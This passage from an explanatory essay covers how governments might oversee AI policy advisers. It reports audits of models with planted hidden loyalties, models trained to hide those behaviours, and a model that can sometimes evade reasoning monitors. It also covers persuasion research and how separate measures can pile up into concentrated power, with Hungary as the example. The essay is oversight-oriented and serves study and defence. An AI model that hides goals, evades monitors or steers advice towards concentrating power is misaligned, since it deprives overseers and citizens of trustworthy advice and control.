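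Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and auditors cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with software. They planted each of 14 behaviours, including the loyalty to Russia, in four versions of Llama, which made 56 models. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right, so the success rates are higher than they would be with a single guess.

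The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used another model to write many fragments of text, which the audited model continued. The audited model concealed less when it worked outside the usual question-and-answer format. Tools that examined internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that examined only output.

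The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. The researchers had trained the hardest models on sample conversations, then penalised them in further training for admitting the behaviour. For this group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone who wanted to conceal a loyalty in a government's adviser would presumably choose the method that is harder to detect.

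One of the behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when users discussed specific laws. An overseer would worry about something similar in a policy adviser. On an easy version, conversation alone revealed it in 1 of 16 runs, while each of the two best tools revealed it in 15. So a general interview can almost always miss a slant confined to one area of policy, even when the right tool would detect it easily.

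Audits can also raise false alarms. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often reported faults they did not have, and the auditing agent wasted time investigating them. Its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. An overseer should therefore treat a model's report of a fault as a lead and check whether its advice shows that fault.

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), a method that compares a model's internal activity with that of a set of reference models ranked the feature for the planted objective first in all six runs. But the objectives included promoting an invented brand of mousse and arguing that the planets move on Ptolemy's epicycles. The method also compared text in which the model was pursuing the objective with text in which it was not, so the auditors already had examples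 of what they were looking for. A ministry could use such a method to confirm a particular slant it already suspected, but if it suspected nothing, it would have no examples to compare.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes reveals a problem. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, models rewarded for bad advice sometimes wrote that they were playing a "bad boy" persona. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor and can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor.

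Models' reasoning may become harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, and that some safety experts fear other companies will copy and extend this design until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

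This means an overseer has strong grounds to investigate if an adviser's reasoning mentions helping the governing party win, but she learns little if the reasoning mentions only road safety.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an adviser has a hidden goal, and an audit finds nothing. If such audits find 58 per cent of hidden goals and never raise false alarms, the overseer's estimate should fall to about 4.5 per cent. If they find 22 per cent, it should fall only to about 8 per cent.

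Even these success rates may not carry over from planted goals to real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a goal that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether the tools would help as much with behaviour that nobody planted. The agent in AuditBench also worked from the premise that there was something to find. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the results do not show how often the agent would have reported one in a model that had none.

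Repeating an audit helps only if the earlier failures were due to chance. In AuditBench, audits that used only conversation found one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs. They rarely found another, in which the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. Ten more such audits would probably have missed this second behaviour, but a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation found it in 29 of 32 runs on the easier versions. An overseer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on several different methods instead of repeating one.

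A hidden goal is harder to detect if it influences the system's advice only in rare circumstances. If it affects one brief in 1,000, a test on 500 randomly chosen briefs has a 61 per cent chance of including none that are affected. A tester would need about 3,000 briefs to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and would still have to recognise it. The tester can improve these odds by choosing more briefs on the subjects where a hidden goal would do most damage, such as elections, courts, the press and emergency powers.

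The result also applies only to the system the auditors examined. Einwiller and colleagues point out that a company could replace an online model without notice, or give auditors a different version from the one everyone else uses, though they saw no evidence that any company does this. The operators should therefore keep a fixed copy of the model and its standing instructions, and the overseer should repeat the tests whenever either changes. She should also keep some of her test briefs secret from the developers, who could otherwise train the adviser to pass them.

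## Judge a single recommendation

An adviser that passes every audit can still give slanted advice, so officials also have to judge each recommendation on its merits. A brief can mislead through its choice of true sentences, so checking that each one is true is not enough.

### How a true brief can mislead

Suppose a benefit system pays 1 million people, and a minister wants to reduce fraud. Option A links government databases so that software can find and suspend suspicious claims. It saves 120 million euros a year and costs 20 million, but it also wrongly suspends some honest people, who each lose 1,500 euros through missed rent, debt and the effort of appealing. Option B audits recipients at random. It saves 80 million and costs 15 million, so it nets 65 million.

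The adviser recommends A. According to its brief, linked databases save 50 per cent more than random audits, they are still the better option after allowing for errors, and 98 per cent of recipients will not be victims of an error.

All of this is true if the software wrongly suspends 2 per cent of recipients. Suspending those 20,000 people causes a loss of 30 million, so A nets 120 − 20 − 30 = 70 million, 5 million more than B. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the loss is 75 million and A nets 25 million, 40 million less than B. At an error rate of e, A nets 100 − 1,500e million, which equals B's 65 million when e is 35/1,500, or about 2.3 per cent. The choice between A and B therefore depends on whether the software will wrongly suspend more than about 23,300 people, and the brief gives the minister no reason to ask about the error rate.

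The 2 per cent may be an honest estimate but too imprecise to show which option is better. Suppose it comes from a pilot in which the software wrongly suspended 20 people out of 1,000. The margin of error is then about 0.9 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be from 1.1 to 2.9 per cent. Reducing the margin to a third of a point would take a pilot of about 6,800 people. If the rate will be either 2 or 5 per cent, and the chance of 5 per cent is more than one in nine, B has the higher expected benefit even if 2 per cent is more likely and A is better at that rate.

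Leaving out a cost can have a larger effect. An adviser whose objective covers only the government's budget would ignore what the suspended people lose and report that A nets 100 million. The example has also favoured B so far by leaving out the cost of auditors' mistakes. If auditors wrongly suspend 2,000 people, B nets 62 million, and A nets more than B as long as its error rate is below about 2.5 per cent. None of these figures includes the loss of privacy or the risk that a later government will use the linked databases to track its critics.

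The baseline is what the adviser compares its options with. Suppose the ministry's existing checks net 68 million a year and either option would replace them. "Option A nets 70 million" is still true, but A improves on the existing checks by only 2 million, and B would be worse than keeping them. A brief could also measure savings against the year when fraud peaked, which would make almost any option look effective.

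Even a careful comparison of A with B will miss a better option if the brief lists only those two. Suppose the ministry could link the databases but have a caseworker contact each person before suspending a payment. If this costs an extra 15 million and prevents three quarters of the errors, it nets 77.5 million when the software's error rate is 2 per cent and about 66 million when it is 5 per cent, more than A or B in either case.

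A correct figure can still give the wrong impression. If the software suspends 100,000 people and 20,000 of them are honest, 20 per cent of its suspensions are wrong. The brief's reassuring figure of 98 per cent comes from counting those errors as a share of all recipients, which is only 2 per cent.

The wording of a question can also slant the answer. Officials are sometimes advised to give a chatbot context, such as which minister they are briefing. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, found that changing a detail such as the minister's name sometimes reversed the policy position that a chatbot presented as "based on the best available evidence" (Marsh, 2026, *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*). The paired briefs used to test for a hidden goal can also reveal this slant if they differ only in the minister's name.

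Every brief involves choosing what to present and how. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that even a writing assistant that avoids political content has to choose which framings, examples or arguments to present. An overseer should therefore ask whether a different reasonable selection would have led to a different decision.

### Do people notice slant?

Experiments suggest that many people do not judge an AI's suggestions independently. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an AI assistant that suggested ways to continue their text and had hidden instructions to argue for one side. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side in their sentences as those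 who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The assistants shifted opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, which is usually considered small.

Only 10 per cent of participants who shared the assistant's view noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it. Laziness does not fully explain the assistant's influence, because participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on their posts leaned toward its side. The researchers deliberately made the assistant strongly one-sided, so the experiment shows what such a tool can do but not what an ordinary one does. Still, an official who edits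 a regulation that the adviser drafted is in much the same position as these writers.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' opinions again moved toward the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. Explaining the bias to them before or after the exercise did not reduce the shift, as Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports. A ministry therefore shouldn't rely on a notice at the top of each brief to protect readers from an adviser's possible bias.

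Asking officials to approve the final text may not be enough either. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI, and 11,091 others read them without knowing which were AI-assisted. The writers seemed more opinionated and more competent when they used AI. They objected to many of the distortions, but preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them. If a minister's staff write their comments with AI, the minister may think they feel more strongly about a proposal than they do.

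In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to a policy decision than these writing experiments did. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and asked each to act as a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Participants proposed a budget, received feedback from a language model, discussed it with the model and then made a final decision. The researchers had given each person a liberal, conservative or neutral model without telling them.

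Participants moved toward their model's political side even when it was not their own. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. After talking to the liberal model, Republicans cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. About 54 per cent of those with a biased model recognised the bias, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that this protected them. The sample was too small to rule out some protection, and the researchers asked about bias only after the conversation. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were slightly less affected on some measures, but this is weak evidence that such knowledge helps, because the researchers could not assign it at random.

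The models exerted this influence in a similar way to the benefit example. The biased and neutral models used similar persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values, but emphasised different aspects of the budget. For instance, the conservative model's messages focused more on security, and the liberal model's on equality. An official who can recognise loaded language or bad arguments would find little to object to in either model's messages.

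The participants were not officials, the money was imaginary, and they had no time to consult colleagues. Many more people would defend a real budget. But the participants began with some opinion about schools and policing, while a minister reading about database error rates may have none.

Colleagues are less help in spotting a slanted recommendation if they all use the same adviser. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including support for public policies. The AI pulled people's decisions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although the worry being tested was that it would flatter people and push them further in the direction they already leaned. This may be good for a divided public, but disagreement among officials is one way a ministry discovers a slanted brief.

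### Persuasion by volume

An adviser that can answer questions can also defend its recommendation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or in competition, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation in which an AI system or a person tried to persuade them.

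The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a conversation about an unrelated subject did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Of the people who began opposed to a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of human persuaders. The gap between AI and the debaters narrowed to 4.1 points after the debaters had two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them.

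The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed. Its usual replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People also could hardly tell when they were hearing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

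Unlike these systems, a government's AI adviser may not have been told to win an argument. But the result gives a ministry good reason to worry when a recommendation comes with 40 facts supporting one option and five supporting the other. Simply shortening the brief might make it less persuasive, but would also make it easier to omit relevant facts. A better rule is to give each serious option the same space, put the full calculations in an annex, and have someone check every claim that the decision depends on.

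Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about public opinion, since a single conversation does not convert many people for good. But if a minister signs a regulation the same afternoon he is persuaded, it will still be in force after he has forgotten why the argument convinced him. A delay of some days between the advice and the signature would give him time to hear from people outside the conversation.

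### Do officials defer to the machine?

Automation bias would make all of this worse, but experiments with officials don't show that they simply defer to algorithms. In work published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

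In a further study, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an often negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers called this selective adherence. When they repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence. They ran this study shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm, and they suggested that the scandal had made officials more careful.

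In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. They were selective, trusting and following its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust.

Selective acceptance protects against some slant, because an experienced officer may reject a recommendation that looks wrong to him and sometimes be right. But it offers no protection when the adviser and the ministry have the same slant. A minister who already believes that benefit fraud is everywhere will see nothing odd in a brief that favours linked databases, and may never ask where the 2 per cent came from. An interior ministry may just as readily accept advice that gives the police more power. The people most likely to find the flaw are those who dislike the conclusion, so a ministry should ask one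 of them to check the figures, even if he usually loses the argument.

Newer work gives some reason to doubt officials' own impressions of an AI tool. In a randomised trial on real past cases, published in 2026, examiners rated an AI fact-finding assistant highly, but it did not improve the quality or efficiency of their work. A comparison with historical records had suggested a substantial improvement. In another experiment, 813 Italian policymakers strongly disliked the idea of evidence summaries produced entirely by AI and preferred summaries drafted by AI and reviewed by experts. That experiment recorded only stated preferences and did not test whether expert reviewers would catch a slanted selection of evidence.

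AI advice can also improve decisions. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States on four common errors of judgement, including people's tendency to keep investing in a failing project because of what they have already spent. AI could reduce these biases, but the effect depended on the bias and on whether people saw the advice automatically, had to request it, or saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. A ministry that rejected all AI advice could still make biased decisions. It could instead test different ways of presenting the advice on past cases where it knows what went wrong.

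### Losing the skill to check

An official can check the adviser only if he can still do the analysis himself. The best-known evidence that people may lose this ability comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. They looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

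The share of these examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The figures cover 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune that the result surprised him and that overreliance on AI might partly explain it (Rogelberg, 2025).

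The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or season may have caused some of the fall. Later evidence is mixed. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* mentions a prospective trial that found no gain or loss of skill, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, describes a "reassuring signal". The Polish result suggests that experts can lose skill within months, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

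The finding about adenoma detection applies only partly to policy advice. Looking for adenomas is a visual task that a doctor repeats hundreds of times a year, and hospitals routinely count how many he finds. Policy analysis involves fewer cases, more kinds of reasoning and results that may take years to appear, so nobody can use the fall of 6 percentage points to estimate how fast a ministry economist would lose her skills. The ministry would also find any loss much harder to notice, because it has no equivalent of the detection rate.

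To get a baseline, the ministry could give its analysts a set of old proposals with known flaws before introducing the adviser, and record how many flaws they find without help. It can then repeat the test every year with a new set and have analysts regularly do some real appraisals without the adviser. This takes time that the adviser was supposed to save, but new staff will need the practice even more, since they may otherwise never be asked to do a full appraisal alone.

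### A procedure for checking a recommendation

Before opening the adviser's recommendation, the responsible official should write down which option he prefers, the figures he expects and what would change his mind. This kind of record, used earlier to measure the adviser's influence, can also improve the decision. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made a forecast about a municipal task, saw advice and then made a final forecast. When they saw recommendations from two AI sources, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first judgement. If an official expects an error rate of 5 per cent and two systems both estimate 2 per cent, this weighting gives him a final estimate of 3 per cent, at which B is still better. Without a figure of his own, he would probably have used 2 per cent and chosen A.

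An AI adviser can still influence people who have written down a first judgement. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their minds about 33 per cent of the time when it disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Using the system also made their own judgements more biased. After a year with the adviser, an official's first judgement may already reflect its earlier advice, so the ministry should also ask people who rarely use it.

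Someone should then recompute the ranking from the original figures, not the adviser's summary. In the benefit example this takes a few lines of arithmetic. The new ranking should also count costs to people outside the ministry and include the option of changing nothing. If the adviser or its operators cannot provide the figures, the official should treat the recommendation as an opinion and look for other evidence.

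Next, she can change each assumption until the ranking reverses. The table shows this for the benefit example, with one of the adviser's figures changed at a time.

| Assumption | Adviser's figure | B wins if the figure is | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings from A | 120 million | below 115 million | −4% |
| Savings from B | 80 million | above 85 million | +6% |
| Error rate of A | 2% | above 2.33% | +17% |
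| Loss per wrongful suspension | 1,500 | above 1,750 | +17% |
| Cost of running A | 20 million | above 25 million | +25% |

The estimate of A's savings needs even more scrutiny than the error rate, because overstating it by a little over 4 per cent is enough to make the wrong option win. The official also has to consider how uncertain each figure is. Running costs may be known to within 1 per cent from a signed contract, while the error rate of new software could easily be double the forecast. Small changes can also combine to reverse the ranking. If A saves 117 million and has an error rate of 2.2 per cent, B wins, although neither change would be enough alone.

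The official should then ask the adviser to make the best case for the strongest option it rejected, at the same length as the case for its recommendation. The answer should include the conditions under which that option would be better, such as an error rate above 2.3 per cent. He should also ask which options the adviser left out and why, and ask the people affected by the policy the same question. Welfare lawyers, for example, would probably think of contacting people before suspending their payments, because their clients would have complained about not getting a call. The adviser may write a weak case for an option it rejected, so where possible someone who prefers that option should write it. A second AI system can serve as another critic.

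If the ranking is still fragile, the official should not treat the 5 million difference as a reason to prefer A. He could run a larger pilot or choose the option that is easier to undo. The ministry can stop random audits next year, but once several agencies depend on linked databases, separating them will be difficult. He can also reasonably give weight to effects that nobody has priced, such as how much the measure would let the government learn about its citizens, though that effect builds up over many measures and may be barely visible in any one of them.

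A busy ministry cannot check every recommendation this way. It should always check measures that affect elections, courts, the press, policing or personal data, along with a random sample of the rest, so that nobody can predict which ones will go unchecked. It can also test whether the checks work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants identified aircraft before and after seeing advice, some of which was deliberately wrong. An overseer could similarly put an error into a practice brief, such as a missing option or an inflated saving, and count how many officials find it before they sign.

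## Judge the recommendations together

Suppose an AI policy adviser has to reduce a ministry's running costs and makes four recommendations over three years. Six agencies should pool their personal records in one ministry database. During shortages, the ministry's rules should take effect without public comment. The data regulator, a small independent office, should become part of the ministry. Appeals should go to a panel of ministry staff instead of an outside tribunal. Each measure saves 10 million euros a year, and officials who recalculate the figures find them correct.

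Together, the four briefs, none of which dealt with protests, have left the ministry holding the records, writing the rules, supervising itself and hearing the complaints. If it rations diesel and a haulier who led a protest loses his allowance, he may suspect that someone looked up his file. But the regulator who would investigate now works for the minister, and so does the panel that will hear his appeal.

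Someone who approves each measure separately can miss this. Suppose officials try to misuse a record 10,000 times a year, and each success costs somebody 20,000 euros. Before any of the measures is adopted, there are four checks: agencies that can refuse to share a file, public comment on new rules, the regulator and the tribunal. Each check stops four out of five of the attempts that reach it, and each measure removes one check.

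| Measures adopted | Successful misuses a year | Cost added by the latest measure | Saving from the latest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | – |
| One | 80 | 1.3 million | 10 million |
| Two | 400 | 6.4 million | 10 million |
| Three | 2,000 | 32 million | 10 million |
| Four | 10,000 | 160 million | 10 million |

Each of the four measures, judged alone against the original system, costs 1.3 million euros and saves 10 million, so officials approve it. Together, the four cost about 200 million and save 40 million, although officials would expect them to cost about 5 million.

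An official who compared the third measure with the system as it stood by then would have refused it. Successive gains and losses add up to the total change, so a series of real improvements cannot leave a country worse off than when it started. If the country ends up worse off, at least one assessment left out a cost or used an outdated baseline. Careful people can easily use an outdated baseline. For example, someone writing the brief on appeals may copy a sentence from a document written before the merger, which says that the independent regulator will still protect the public.

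The example assumes that each measure removes a check completely. If the ministry's internal versions still stopped half of all attempts, only 625 would succeed, and the savings would exceed the cost. But these bodies may stop clerks who snoop on their neighbours but not misuse that the minister wants. They would then all fail in the same cases, which are the ones that matter most for authoritarian rule.

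### Keep a ledger of powers

Operators can record who gains which power from each measure. This ledger covers the four recommendations.

| Measure | Information | Rule-making | Supervision | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Six separate agencies | Ministry, after public comment | Independent regulator | Outside tribunal |
| Pool the records | Ministry | – | – | – |
| Skip comment in shortages | – | Ministry alone, during shortages | – | – |
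| Move the regulator | – | – | Ministry | – |
| Create the internal panel | – | – | – | Ministry |
| Position now | Ministry | Ministry alone, during shortages | Ministry | Ministry |

The last row contains information that was in none of the briefs. Operators should update it before each decision, and ministers should see it alongside the new recommendation. They could also agree to have the whole set reassessed whenever one body gains power in a second column. In the example, this rule would prompt a reassessment at the second measure, before the costs exceed the savings. It would also prompt one in many harmless cases, but each false alarm would take only a few days' work.

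The entries should say who decides when an exception applies. If the ministry itself decides when there is a shortage, the exception could cover 30 days in one year and 300 in another. The ledger should also show who can appoint and dismiss the people in each body, since a regulator may be independent on paper while the minister chooses its head. Powers that move to three different ministries may still all end up with one cabinet. The adviser can draft the entries, but somebody else should check them, because any slant in the brief could carry over into the ledger.

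A ledger can also reveal steering. Suppose 10 of the adviser's 30 recommendations would move a power, and 9 of those would move it toward the government. If each direction were equally likely, 9 or more would go toward the government only about 1 per cent of the time. An honest cost-cutter might produce the same pattern, because merging offices is a common way to save money, so the pattern doesn't prove a hidden goal. The operators still have to decide whether they want power to shift toward the government.

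### Rules that each exist in some democracy

The adviser could defend most of these measures by citing other countries, but those countries have safeguards. Danish agencies link records through a personal number, but Denmark has an independent data regulator. EU law requires such regulators, so a precedent for moving the regulator would have to come from outside the EU. American agencies can skip public comment when they have good cause, but courts can overturn a rule. British benefit claimants usually have to ask the department to reconsider before they can appeal, but they can still go to a tribunal afterwards.

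In *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013), Kim Lane Scheppele, who studies constitutions at Princeton University, argues that a government can combine reasonable rules, each found in some democracy, and still produce an undemocratic system because of how the rules interact. She calls such a state a Frankenstate. A reviewer who checks only one rule at a time will therefore fail to detect it.

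She gives an example in *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order*, which she drafted in 2016. German law allowed the population of an electoral district to differ from the average by up to 25 per cent, although the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommended no more than 10. This did little harm in Germany because half the members of parliament came from party lists, and those seats were allocated so that the overall result was proportional. Hungary's new districts also varied by up to 25 per cent, but Hungary combined them with a rule based on Italy's that gives the winning party extra seats. Scheppele describes the resulting system as one of the most disproportionate in Europe.

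An invented parliament with 100 district seats and 100 list seats shows the interaction. The governing party gets 45 per cent of the vote but wins 60 districts, partly because its opponents' districts have more people in them. If the list seats are used to correct the district result, the party receives 30 of them and has 90 of the 200 seats, which matches its share of the vote, so the district map gives it no advantage. If the list seats are shared out by vote regardless of the district result, it receives 45 of them, and the same map gives it a majority, with 105 seats.

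Precedents for individual rules are also easy to find. Suppose an adviser searches 50 democracies for four rules that strengthen the government, and each democracy has a 1 in 20 chance of having each rule, independently of the others. The chance of finding a precedent for every rule is about 73 per cent, but the chance that any single country has all four is about 1 in 3,000. The United Arab Emirates' Cabinet AI Advisor compares each subject with practice abroad. A comparison made one subject at a time would offer reassurance about each rule without showing whether any country has all of them.

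Constitutions borrow from one another, so a new combination of rules is not suspicious in itself. Officials can ask what prevents a borrowed rule from doing harm in the country it comes from, and whether their own country has the same protection. If that protection is an independent tribunal, the adviser should not also recommend closing their own tribunal.

### Hungary after 2010

Hungary is the clearest case of people doing this without AI. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally won two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes. By January 2012 Hungary had a new constitution in force and a new election law. Fidesz nominees filled the whole media council for nine-year terms. In 2013 an amendment cancelled the Constitutional Court's case law from before the new constitution.

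Hungary's changes to judges' retirement rules show why a ledger has to record who gains. In 2011 the government lowered the retirement age for judges to 62, which would force out senior judges. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled this unlawful in 2012. In 2013 the government removed the age limit for the Constitutional Court so that five judges it preferred could stay, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026). Either rule looks normal, because some democracies have a retirement age for their highest judges and some have none, but both changes gave the government more influence over the courts.

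In the 2014 election, Fidesz and its ally won 67 per cent of the seats with 45 per cent of the vote. Outside bodies were slow to reclassify Hungary. Freedom House stopped calling it a consolidated democracy in 2015 and moved it from "free" to "partly free" in 2019. In 2020 V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that measures democracy, classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy, meaning a country that holds elections without the conditions that make them fair. The European Parliament used a similar term in 2022. By 2020, Orbán had been in office for ten years and had won two elections under rules his own party had written.

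Lawyers and European institutions criticised Hungary's new constitution from the start, and in 2014 Orbán said openly that he was building an "illiberal state". Hungary is therefore good evidence of how ordinary-looking rules can combine, but not of how a government can fail to see where its measures are leading. In *Autocratic Legalism*, Scheppele suggests that the first warning sign is a leader's sustained attack on the institutions that check him. A ministry drifting towards authoritarian rule may never attack anyone, so its overseer would have to look directly for the loss of checks.

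On 12 April 2026 voters removed Orbán after 16 years, as Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026) reported. Turnout reached a record 79.6 per cent, and Tisza, the party of former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won 141 of 199 seats, according to bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026). This counts against Scheppele's 2016 claim that such leaders change the rules so that nobody else can win the next election. But one defeat does not show that the elections were fair, because a party that can win a majority of seats with 45 per cent of the vote will still lose if its support falls far enough.

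Disproportionate electoral rules help whoever wins, but Tisza would have won two thirds of the seats even without the rule that gives the winner extra seats, according to an analysis by the research institute Political Capital cited in Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). Magyar's government then used its majority to change the constitution quickly. It published an amendment on 22 June and gave the public five days to comment. Parliament had passed it by 13 July, according to n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026).

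The amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz members had elected. The Irish Times' *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026) reports that he signed it because he felt bound by the letter of the law, then left office. The amendment also set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which affected the court's president, and limited members of parliament to 12 years. Magyar Nemzet, a newspaper hostile to the new government, calculates in *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026) that the 12-year limit affects none of Tisza's members but half of the opposition's. It adds that a separate eight-year limit on prime ministers currently applies only to Orbán, because it counts terms since 1990.

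Human Rights Watch accepted that the government had a mandate to repair the damage, including Fidesz's packing of state institutions with loyalists, but objected to the haste and compared the new retirement age with the one from 2011. The government said the changes were urgent. Both can be right, and the ledger would have to record the changes in the same way whichever party made them. Sulyok had asked the Venice Commission for an opinion in May, and Magyar Nemzet expected it in December, about five months after he left office.

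Some checks still work. In December the Constitutional Court struck down parts of the new government's law on state assets, Balaton Zeitung's *Magyar* reports. The government has also begun to prepare a new constitution, with a 40-member advisory council in which the governing party has 10 seats, according to Fakti's *Péter Magyar launches process for a new constitution of Hungary*. Magyar wants to stop every future two-thirds majority from rewriting the text. This would protect the courts but could also lock in his own party's choices. In a 2026 interview with ECPS, a centre that studies populism, Scheppele named three priorities for a lasting recovery: reforming the Constitutional Court, restoring judicial checks and redesigning the election system.

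### Would a democracy index warn the operators?

Operators might hope to learn from a published index whether their country was becoming less democratic. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and relies largely on experts' ratings of such things as the fairness of elections and the freedom of the press. V-Dem Institute's *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT) dataset v2.0* (2020) explains how researchers use the index to identify episodes of autocratisation, which are periods of substantial democratic decline. By default, an episode begins when the index falls by at least 0.01 in one year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches at least 0.1.

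A country that starts at 0.80 and loses 0.02 a year will take five years to reach that second threshold. V-Dem will then date the decline from its first year, but by that time the operators will have worked through more than a full four-year parliamentary term. A country that loses 0.008 every year never starts an episode, although after 20 years it will have fallen to 0.64. Real scores move less smoothly, so one bad year would probably trigger the first threshold at some point, but this method has the most trouble detecting a slow, even decline.

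An episode is also a poor predictor of the end result. *Episodes of regime transformation*, by Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, identifies 680 episodes between 1900 and 2019, some toward democracy and some away from it. According to Our World in Data, about 32 per cent of episodes lead to a change of regime. Some of the rest could not have done so, because the country was a democracy becoming more democratic or an autocracy becoming harsher.

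The latest edition, V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), counts 44 countries in decline in 2025, with media censorship in 32 of them and repression of civil society in 30, according to Democracy Without Borders. The United States lost its classification as a liberal democracy. Albania moved from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy in the year its government presented the AI minister Diella, but the figures don't link the two events. V-Dem also warns that classifications are less certain for countries near a threshold.

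According to the V-Dem Institute, leaders who weakened democracy over the past 25 years most often targeted freedom of expression, followed by the rule of law and checks on power. The ledger above has no column for expression because none of the four measures affected it. A ledger for real use also needs columns for the press and elections.

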